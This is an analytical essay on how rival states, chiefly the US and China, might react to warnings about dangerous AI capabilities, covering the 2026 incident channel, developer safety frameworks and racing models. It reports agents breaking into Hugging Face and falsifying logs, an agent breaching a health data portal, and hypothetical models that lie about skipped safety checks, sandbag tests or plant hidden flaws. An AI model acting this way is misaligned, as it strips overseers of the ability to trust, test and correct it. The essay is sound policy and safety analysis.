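# Warnings of shared AI dangers and of strategic AI abilities: how rival states respond

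## Why states might warn each other about dangerous AI abilities

Some advanced AI systems turn out to have abilities that could do serious harm far from the country where a company built them. That country's government may learn of such an ability before any foreign government does, and must then decide whether to warn the others, including rivals. A warning could lead a rival to protect itself or slow its own AI work, but it could also show the rival that a valuable ability is achievable and prompt it to race to develop it. If rivals react differently to warnings about different kinds of abilities, a government that knew this could write its rules for warnings accordingly.

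The choice became a practical one in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. As of mid-November, neither government had published rules for using it.

### Frontier systems and how developers test them

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what any developer can currently build. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, code and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and use tools such as a web browser. An agent is a model that uses such tools to work through a long task largely on its own. Few companies can pay for the computing power needed to train a frontier system, and most of those that can are American or Chinese.

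Such a model acquires its abilities in training, without anyone programming them one by one, and the developer has to discover them afterwards by experiment. Engineers can predict fairly well that a larger training run will produce a more capable model, but they are much worse at predicting which specific abilities it will have. A new model can therefore surprise both the company that built it and the government that hosts the company.

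Developers usually start testing by listing which abilities would worry them and how much of each would call for stronger protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published documents of this sort. The lists typically include help with making biological weapons, cyber offence, and AI research automation, which means AI systems designing and training further AI systems. Testers then build tasks that stand in for the feared activity. For cyber offence, they might set up a practice network with weaknesses, let the model try to break in, and record how far it gets and how often. They give the model tools and several attempts. Many also use a version that does not refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would hide the ability.

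Deception is harder to test for. One method is to give the model a task that it cannot finish honestly, then compare its account of the work with the computer's record of what it did. Some testers also read the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. A bad result is fairly informative, but a good one is less so because a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Cyber tests can also miss an ability, since a model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools and succeed a month later with better ones. Whether a system has an ability is therefore a judgement on which competent testers can disagree.

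A capability crossing occurs when testers find that an AI system has an ability that a developer or government had already marked as dangerous. The system may have had the ability before testers found it. Thresholds differ, so the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's.

### Reporting a crossing and reporting an accident

A notification here is a message from one government to another, under an agreed procedure, reporting a threshold crossing or an incident. Much of the public discussion has been about incidents, particularly accidents that have already done harm.

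In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. The agents reportedly falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI said the model got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, and that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

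If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had traces of an intrusion from an American company's computers and no way of knowing whether anyone had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in a passage that The Straits Times quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He wrote that it is unclear how either capital "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". An accident notification is largely meant to supply that missing explanation. The receiver can often see part of the event already, and the sender has a selfish reason to send one, because silence could bring retaliation.

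A company's laboratory tests may show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability before anything has happened abroad. The rival state then has no damage to inspect, so it must either take the sender's word or ask for proof, which may itself be sensitive (the test tasks, say, or the technique that drew the ability out of the model). The warning also reveals how far the sender's industry has advanced. A government that keeps quiet may face no consequences, at least for a while, since the rival may never find out.

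A crossing report can reach a rival state in time for it to repair its networks or change how it trains its own models. A report of an accident comes too late to prevent that accident, though it may help prevent the next one.

Shared dangers and strategic abilities can overlap. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident with a victim, and it was also evidence of what several hundred agents could do together.

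### Two reports and the reactions people might expect

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that a model under development in California deceives its developers. The model has claimed to complete safety checks that it skipped, and further training has only made the false claims harder to catch. Chinese companies train their models by broadly similar methods, so Beijing now has a reason to suspect its own systems and little reason to want a copy of the American one. The fear behind such a report is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This kind of crossing is hazard-revealing, meaning that the report mainly raises the rival's estimate of the risk of a disaster that would harm both sides. On the optimistic view, Beijing responds with caution.

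Now suppose Washington reports that a model can break into defended computer networks without human help. Beijing learns that such a tool is possible and that the United States has one. Beijing's own military and intelligence services could use one too. This crossing is advantage-revealing, meaning the report mainly raises the rival's estimate of how much the ability is worth to the state that has it, or of the rival's own chance of getting it. One would naturally expect Beijing to speed up its own AI development.

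Both expectations could be wrong. Chinese officials could see the report of a deceptive model as a trick to slow them down, or as evidence that American developers were further ahead than they had thought. They might respond to the report about network intrusion by repairing their defences or by negotiating. The dispute is over how often, and under what conditions, the simple pattern holds.

### What the United States and China have agreed

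US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He presented this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on AI chips were outside the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen the issue. Xinhua, China's official news agency, listed AI among the subjects of the meeting but did not address the proposal.

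The United States and China reached an agreement within the week, during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. The White House announced it on the evening of the 25th in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose AI passage Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text a day later, as one item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two passages are a few sentences long and nearly parallel.

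| | White House wording, as reprinted by Tulsa Today | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
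| Choice of term | the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | no such sentence |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and readers who take the American wording that way might think the channel covers only machines that do not yet exist. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the two governments' sentences side by side and treated the terms as equivalent, which seems right. Neither government used the word "hotline" in its passage, though it is common in press reports.

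The Chinese text also records a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The ministry listed this plan separately from the AI channel, and its wording does not connect the two.

Trump did not present the agreement as a step towards regulation. Before the summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. At the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Khaleej Times reported both remarks in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

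### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text that day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times, in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also quoted his caution that "our interests will not always coincide".

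According to EconoTimes's paraphrase of the speech, either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. This is a little more specific than the September texts because it makes the state whose model is involved the likely sender. It is also an American description, and China's public summary did not mention pre-release testing or human authority over decisions as areas of work.

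Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Bessent afterwards stressed to CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

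Trump said that he and Xi thought at least minimal safety measures were a good thing. When a reporter asked what minimal measures would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, the Czech outlet iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The two countries kept competing. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

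### What remains unpublished

The only public descriptions of what would trigger a warning are "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", Bessent's adjective "serious", and an earlier American phrase about national security events. Neither September text defines an incident, gives an example or sets a level of harm. Outside experts have suggested triggers, such as an agent entering the other country's systems without authorisation, but neither government has publicly adopted one.

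The September texts do not specify whether a message should name the model or its developer, describe the ability involved, or include test evidence. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that public materials also did not cover staffing or what either side should do after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents to them. That requirement would matter even more for crossings, which may leave no trace outside the company.

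Neither passage mentions a model crossing a capability threshold. An "incident" ordinarily means an event, and a worrying test score is hardly one, though a government could stretch "national security event" to cover it. Bessent's planned exchange on testing comes closer, but he spoke of best practices, and two governments can compare how they test for deception without either disclosing that a model has failed. So a government that discovered a deceptive model tomorrow, before it had harmed anyone, would have a channel for warning the other, but no published rule requiring it to.

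The reports from Shenzhen by AsiaOne and VOA add no detail about the channel. They describe the presidents' conversation but do not mention a separate session of the dialogue that both governments had promised for November. Reuters expected the two presidents to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and listed tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

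## What makes a capability crossing reveal a danger or an advantage

A rival reacts to what it learns from a report of a crossing, and two governments can learn different things from the same report. Sorting abilities by type, such as deception or cyber offence, is therefore only a rough basis for a rule on which crossings to report.

### Four beliefs that a report can change

The most obvious factor is the rival's estimate of shared danger, meaning the chance that AI causes a disaster that would harm both countries. A danger to the rival alone does not count. For example, Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A government worried about what foreign systems could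 do to it may well want a similar system for itself. A model that no operator can control is a shared danger because it also threatens the country that built it.

A report can also change how valuable the rival thinks the ability is. Suppose Beijing expected an automated hacker to get into one defended network in ten, but it gets into six in ten in American tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes such models as strengthening defences as well as enabling attacks, so Beijing might value the tool for either use.

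Feasibility also matters, both whether anyone can build the ability and, more importantly, whether the rival can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Information Hazards* (2011) that showing that something can be built, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. The paper predates the current AI industry, but the point readily applies to AI. A team that knows a goal is reachable can keep going after failures that would otherwise have led it to stop.

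The rival also learns something about who is ahead. A government that thought it was two years behind might find that the gap is six months, or the reverse. News about the lead therefore doesn't by itself make a crossing danger-revealing or advantage-revealing. It pushes the crossing towards the advantage-revealing kind when the rival concludes from it that it could get the ability first, or soon after.

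A hazard-revealing report mainly raises the estimate of shared danger, while an advantage-revealing report mainly raises the ability's apparent value or the rival's own chance of getting it. A crossing is mixed if its report does both to a substantial degree.

"Mainly" is hard to apply because these beliefs have no common unit. A rise in the estimated chance of a shared disaster from 1 to 3 per cent could matter more to a government than a rise in estimated feasibility from 50 to 90 per cent. It makes sense to compare such changes by how much they affect the rival's choice between developing as fast as possible and accepting delay for safety. A report that the rival disbelieves, or whose contents it already knows from spies, changes none of these beliefs and belongs to neither kind.

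### One report, two readers

Suppose the US government announces that a model can carry out AI research without human help, and that the model drifted from its instructions during the work. One government, with laboratories close to the same result, already thought it 95 per cent likely that someone could do this. Another thought it 30 per cent likely. If both believe the announcement, the first raises its estimate by five points and the second by seventy. The announcement therefore teaches the first government mostly that such systems drift, and the second mostly that they work.

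Governments also differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Bostrom suggested that the United States might hold back from aggressively developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies so heavily on electronics that it would lose more than its adversaries if effective weapons existed. An automated hacking system could divide governments in a similar way. A government whose hospitals and power grid run on badly maintained software may see a cheap tool that criminals could copy as mostly harmful, while a government with less to lose may see it as a useful weapon.

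Rival states might also disagree about why a model went wrong. Suppose an American model turns out to be deceptive. Beijing learns of a danger at home only if it blames training methods that the two countries' industries share. If it blames American carelessness, it may conclude that its own developers are safe and that the American lead is less secure than it looked. We therefore can't classify the crossing as revealing a danger or an advantage without knowing which explanation the rival believes.

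### Accidents, misuse and information hazards

Three other distinctions are easy to confuse with this one. One is the distinction between an accident and an attack, which depends on whether someone intended the event. Intent does not determine what a rival learns from it. An accidental break-in, like the one at Hugging Face, can show how capable the intruding system is, and a deliberate terrorist attack can alert every government to a shared danger.

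Researchers also separate misuse by people from misbehaviour by the system. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make this distinction by who or what is primarily responsible, to find where to intervene. This helps in choosing safeguards but is a poor guide to a rival's reaction, because their misuse category includes both individuals and nation states. Both governments fear misuse by terrorists, but state misuse may be what the rival itself intends. Misbehaviour corresponds better to shared danger, though a system that copies itself across other people's computers without permission has also shown that it can get into them. Grey and Segerie warn that many risks have several causes, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into one category.

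Bostrom's term "information hazard" is the easiest to confuse with "hazard-revealing". He defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A hazard-revealing report brings news of a danger, and the government that hears it may become safer. Bostrom was concerned with dangers that come from the news itself, and several of his categories describe how a notification could strengthen a rival:

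- An idea hazard exists when a general idea is enough to help someone, without detailed instructions. A rival that learns an ability is feasible has received an idea of this sort.
- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or, in a notification, the test tasks.
- A signalling hazard arises when the act of communicating reveals some hidden quality of the sender, such as its technical progress.

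Even a well-meant warning can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, the risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea that others already know or could look up. An adversary has too many possible ways of doing harm to examine them all, so anything that narrows the search is useful to it. In Bostrom's example, a country that talks mostly about defending against viral attack suggests to its enemies that viruses are promising weapons.

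Suppose Washington warns Beijing that a model has been hiding flaws in the safety code it writes. The Americans mean to report a loss of control, but a Chinese intelligence officer who reads the message may notice that a model can plant flaws that expert reviewers miss, and wonder where else it could plant them. For that officer, the capability crossing is closer to revealing an advantage, even though the Americans described a danger.

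Silence can also reveal an advantage. Bostrom noted that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A government that promptly reported every deceptive model but never mentioned cyber offence would give its rival reason to suspect that it was hiding a valuable cyber capability.

### What the published lists contain

A future notification rule could borrow its categories from existing lists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, includes capability thresholds among the elements that twelve developers' policies share.

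In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing drew up a list of five red lines, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The exact wording of the red lines affects how they should be classified. One forbids an AI system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A company that deliberately set a model to design its successor would not cross this line, although a rival would learn a great deal from hearing that it had done so. Another forbids systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about the other four red lines, so a report of deception would also cast doubt on good results from tests for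 those four.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, where the ability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, where it opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Separate research categories cover abilities that need more study or do not cause harm directly, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but its *Safety* page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

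Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". According to a third-party summary, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, the levels in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), was published on 17 April 2026 and merged the research and misalignment domains, according to a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

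China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, guided a national AI safety framework in 2024 and released an expanded version in September 2025. The Straits Times reported that the later version includes a scenario in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power. Chinese officials who take that scenario seriously have a reason to see danger in a report of automated AI research, where other readers might see mainly a competitive lead.

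| Category | Beliefs that a report would mainly raise | Why | Likely kind, for a rival with frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS: autonomous replication or improvement | Shared danger; for improvement, also value and feasibility | Nobody wants unauthorised copies, but a self-improving system could put its owner ahead | Mixed |
| IDAIS: power seeking | Shared danger | A system that gathers influence for itself threatens any operator | Hazard-revealing |
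| IDAIS: assisting weapon development | Shared danger, value | "Actors" could mean terrorists or a defence ministry | Mixed |
| IDAIS: cyberattacks | Value, feasibility, who is ahead | Armed forces and intelligence services could use it | Advantage-revealing |
| IDAIS: deception | Shared danger | Developers can no longer trust their other tests | Hazard-revealing |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Shared danger | Novices gain most, and states already employ experts | Hazard-revealing |
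| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | Shared danger, value, feasibility | Experts, including a state's own, could make new agents | Mixed |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity | Value, feasibility, who is ahead | It automates attacks on well-defended targets | Advantage-revealing |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Value, feasibility, who is ahead | Every researcher gains a capable assistant | Advantage-revealing |
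| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | All four | Research speeds up greatly, and oversight may not keep pace | Mixed |
| OpenAI research categories: sandbagging, undermining safeguards, autonomous replication | Shared danger | Operators lose the means to test or stop the system | Hazard-revealing |
| OpenAI research category: long-range autonomy | Value, shared danger | A system that needs no direction is more useful and harder to supervise | Mixed |
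| OpenAI research category: nuclear and radiological | Shared danger | Help for terrorists adds little to a state that already has nuclear weapons | Hazard-revealing |
| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Shared danger, value | The answer depends on who gets the help | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind: cyber | Value, feasibility, who is ahead | As for the other cyber categories | Advantage-revealing |
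| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | Value, feasibility | A state could use it to influence opinion abroad | Advantage-revealing |
| Google DeepMind: machine-learning research and misalignment | All four | One domain covers faster research and systems with unintended aims | Mixed |
| China's 2025 framework: loss of control | Shared danger | The system competes with people for control | Hazard-revealing |

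Whether a capability crossing reveals a shared danger or a strategic advantage depends on which state learns of it. For example, a country trying to build its first nuclear bomb would not treat OpenAI's nuclear category as mainly a shared danger.

The cyber labels are also less certain than they look. OpenAI associates its Critical level with catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems, which both capitals would have reason to fear if the model leaked. OpenAI has also warned that deception and unauthorised access become more dangerous as models get better at cyberattack. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, scientists at the fifth IDAIS meeting went further and said that events in the cyber domain should serve as a warning about biological misuse and loss of control. A reader who accepts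 that will find some shared danger in almost any cyber report. Most governments, though, would still first notice that the tool exists and that a rival has it.

### Biological weapons and who gains them

Biological weapons are the hardest category to place, and OpenAI's two thresholds separate the easier case from the harder one. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI associates this level with more frequent terrorism by non-state actors. A government with its own biologists gains little from a model that helps novices catch up with them, but it has good reason to fear attacks by those novices.

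China has backed joint action on this kind of threat, at least in general terms. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai called on countries to act together against the use of AI by terrorists and extremists and to set up global emergency mechanisms, though it did not single out biology. Still, most governments should see a report that a model had reached the High threshold as evidence of a danger.

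A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that American health authorities place in their most serious class. It also reaches that level if, once someone connects it to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or new agent from start to finish without human intervention. Many of these experts work for states. A military programme might want such a model, particularly if its leaders believed they could vaccinate their own population in advance.

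There are good reasons to doubt that rival governments would gain much from the ability. A contagious agent can spread back across the border, and the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits such weapons. OpenAI estimates the harm at millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. Yet governments have pursued biological weapons before, so the sender of a warning cannot assume that a rival sees no value in the ability. Beijing might also suspect that American military laboratories were already using the model. Because that suspicion concerns what the United States could do to China, it would raise Beijing's estimate of the ability's value more than its estimate of the shared danger.

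How a reader interprets a result therefore depends heavily on how the sender describes it. In the same week, testers could find that the same model can guide a novice through a known procedure and that it can design an agent nobody has seen before. The first finding would make a reader think of terrorism, while the second describes something a weapons programme might want.

### Whether one threshold covers both kinds

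Most of the lists put shared dangers and useful abilities under one heading. IDAIS calls all five of its categories red lines, including power seeking and cyberattack. DeepMind applies critical capability levels to both misuse and misalignment, and since April its merged domain has covered both faster AI research and unintended aims. The World Economic Forum (2025) also applies red lines to both harmful uses and harmful autonomous behaviour, and lists self-replication next to breaking into computers in its examples.

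OpenAI's framework fits this description only in part. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biology, cyber offence and self-improvement, all of which could be valuable to a state at some level. It sets no such thresholds for the research categories of sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which are the clearest signs of a system that resists its developers. If a model undermines its safeguards, OpenAI plans to require that the case for those safeguards still hold, but only if the model has already reached High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in places such as California, lists loss of control alongside cybersecurity, weapons and harmful manipulation.

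It makes sense for a company to treat the two kinds together, because it has to decide how closely to guard a model and whether to release it. OpenAI tracks a category only if it involves a harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these conditions depends on whether another state would want the ability.

A government choosing what to tell a rival would need to notice what each list leaves out. If it copied OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds into a notification rule, it would have to report a powerful hacking model that followed its operators' instructions, but not a weaker model that deceived them.

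## Why a warning of shared danger might make a rival slow down

People who favour warning a rival about a dangerous AI system usually hope the rival will then slow down. A government that learns its AI work could end in a disaster for everyone, itself included, seems to have good reason to take more care, but it also has something to lose by slowing down and may doubt that its own caution would prevent the disaster. A simple calculation shows when fear of the disaster should outweigh these concerns.

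### The racing test

Suppose the rival has two options. It can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or it can choose restraint, which means accepting delay for the sake of safety. Let V be the value to the rival of leading in AI, and D its loss in a disaster. If the rival chooses restraint, it has some chance p of ending up in the lead, and there is some chance q of a disaster. Racing adds a to its chance of leading and r to the chance of a disaster. The expected payoffs are:

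- racing: (p + a) × V − (q + r) × D
- restraint: p × V − q × D

The rival's net gain from racing is a × V − r × D, so it races if a × V is greater than r × D.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of leading (V) is 100 and the harm from a disaster (D) is 1,000. If racing adds 0.3 to the rival's chance of leading and 0.02 to the chance of disaster, the rival races, because its expected gain of 30 exceeds its expected loss of 20. If a warning then convinces it that racing adds 0.05 to the chance of disaster, the expected loss rises to 50 and restraint becomes the better choice. With these values, restraint is better whenever the added chance of disaster (r) is above 0.03.

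The terms p and q have dropped out. Suppose the rival previously put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent under restraint and 12 per cent if it raced, and the warning raises these to 30 and 32 per cent. The rival is now far more frightened, but r is still 0.02, so it still races. To slow the rival, a warning has to change its estimate of how much its own racing adds to the danger.

This is slightly too simple, because a government gains little from leading if the race ends in disaster. A higher overall danger therefore makes leading worth less. In the last example, if the rival would have had a 35 per cent chance of leading without racing, the warning cuts the expected gain from racing from about 26 to about 20, which is roughly equal to the expected loss. So a warning of shared danger can have some effect, but mainly on a rival that was already close to undecided.

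A warning will lead a rival to hold back only if the rival believes it and thinks the danger applies to its own systems. The rival also has to think that holding back would reduce the danger enough to make up for the position it would lose. Each of these conditions is open to serious objections.

### Believing a warning from a competitor

A government that receives a warning from a rival knows that the rival would benefit if the government slowed down. Some in China have already called American warnings self-serving. This suspicion is the subject of *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The model has two competing AI laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence of danger.

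Because the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, they will act only when the risk is very high, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed). The paper also finds that a laboratory that selects its evidence to make a danger look more severe can undermine trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the receiver can almost verify the evidence for itself.

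The racing test can show roughly how much suspicion it takes to spoil a warning. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real. Racing adds 0.06 to the chance of disaster if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not, so the rival's estimate of r is 0.02, as in the earlier example. A warning from a sender it trusted completely would raise r to 0.06. But if the rival thinks the sender would have issued the same warning half the time even without a real danger, the warning raises its belief only to 33 per cent and r only to about 0.027, so it keeps racing. With these numbers, the warning works only if the rival puts the chance of such a false alarm below 37.5 per cent.

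A warning is more believable when the rival is close to being able to verify it. If Beijing could check a claim within a month, Washington would have little to gain from a false one and would lose credibility for its next warning. A rival this close to checking would probably have discovered the danger soon anyway, so the most believable warnings add the least new information. I think they are still useful, because running a known test is much quicker than finding out that one needs it. For deception, the sender could share the tasks on which its model gave deceptive answers and the method that detected them, though these may themselves be sensitive.

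A rival further behind would find the warning harder to check, because its own models may not yet be able to deceive anyone in the same way, and the test could find nothing. The rival would then have to judge the sender by its conduct. If the sender stopped its own training run, that would be some evidence that the warning was sincere, since a bluffer would rather avoid the delay.

The model is about laboratories, whose staff can at least understand one another's evidence. Governments have spies, who might make checking that evidence easier. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

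### Thinking that the danger applies at home

A rival can believe every word of a warning and still blame the sender's carelessness instead of the training methods that both countries use.

A hazard warning could make a rival speed up if the rival thinks its own safety work is better than the other state's. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do practically all the mental work that people do. Each state may think its own safety work is better, which gives it an extra reason to be first. Tan calls this the saviour premium and calculates it as the loss in a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of a safe outcome.

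Suppose Beijing thinks a Chinese AGI would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe and an American one an 85 per cent chance. With D at 1,000, the premium is 50. Washington then reports that its most advanced model deceives its developers, and Beijing lowers the American figure to 75 per cent but not the Chinese one. The premium rises to 150. In the racing test, r has become negative, because Beijing thinks racing would prevent something worse. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their own work in this way.

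A warning could make a rival hurry instead, but this risk has limits. A state that is far behind can't prevent harm by hurrying, because it won't develop the AI first. The added reason to hurry also disappears if the rival tests its own models and finds the same fault. A warning that includes a usable test is therefore much safer to send than one that only describes the fault.

### Whether restraint would lower the danger

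Tan's main result is a more general challenge to the idea that a warning of shared danger might make a rival slow down. If the AGI system is safe, a state gets the prize by deploying first and little or nothing if its rival does. If the system is unsafe, the state suffers the same disaster whoever deploys first, so the size of the disaster does not affect how much better off the state is by deploying first.

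Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a safe outcome is 90 per cent, the prize is 100, the loss in a disaster is 1,000 and the cost of deployment is 10. Going first is worth 90 − 100 − 10, or −20, and letting the other state go first is worth −100. The state therefore goes first, although it expects to lose by doing so. If the disaster were twice as bad, the figures would be −120 and −200, so going first would still be better by 80. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the potential disaster gets worse. On this account, smaller disasters that serve as warning shots would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

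This result does not settle how rivals respond to warnings, partly because it depends on leaving out the possibility that nobody deploys yet. In Tan's comparison, some state is about to deploy, with the same chance of disaster whichever state it is, so r is zero from the start. Tan defends this by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may be right for the last weeks of a race, but a warning is supposed to change whether each side accelerates, and the model treats that as fixed.

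The other reason is that the probability of disaster stays in Tan's formula, although its size cancels out. A system that is likely to fail is less likely to deliver the prize. If deployment costs 10 and the loser gets nothing, the prize has to be worth about 11 for a state to go first when the chance of safety is 90 per cent, and 20 when it is 50 per cent. News that models deceive their developers concerns the probability of disaster, so it can raise that threshold. Still, an increase from 11 to 20 makes no difference to a state that values the prize at 100.

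*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models the earlier stage, when the other side's choice is still open. Two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and acceleration. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

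The result depends on whether (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c, where 0.5 − x is how much acceleration raises the chance of leading, A − B is the value of leading, and c is the added expected loss. This is the racing test in different notation. The table uses A = 110, B = 10 and x = 0.2, which gives the same gain of 30 as before. Its values of c are the expected losses before and after the warning.

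| Shared cost c | What the other country does | Rival's payoff at the normal pace | Rival's payoff if it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Normal pace | 60 | 70 |
| 20 | Accelerates | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | Normal pace | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | Accelerates | −20 | 10 |

When c is 20, the rival does better by accelerating whatever the other country does, which is the classic prisoner's dilemma. When c is 50, the rival does better by holding back if the other country also holds back. But if the other country accelerates, the last row shows that the rival still does better by accelerating, because it bears the shared cost either way and may as well try to win. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone, but mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too.

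So a warning can make restraint possible without bringing it about. The rival also needs to expect the sender to hold back, and it has little reason to expect this if the sender's own companies continue development. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. In a version of the model where the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime.

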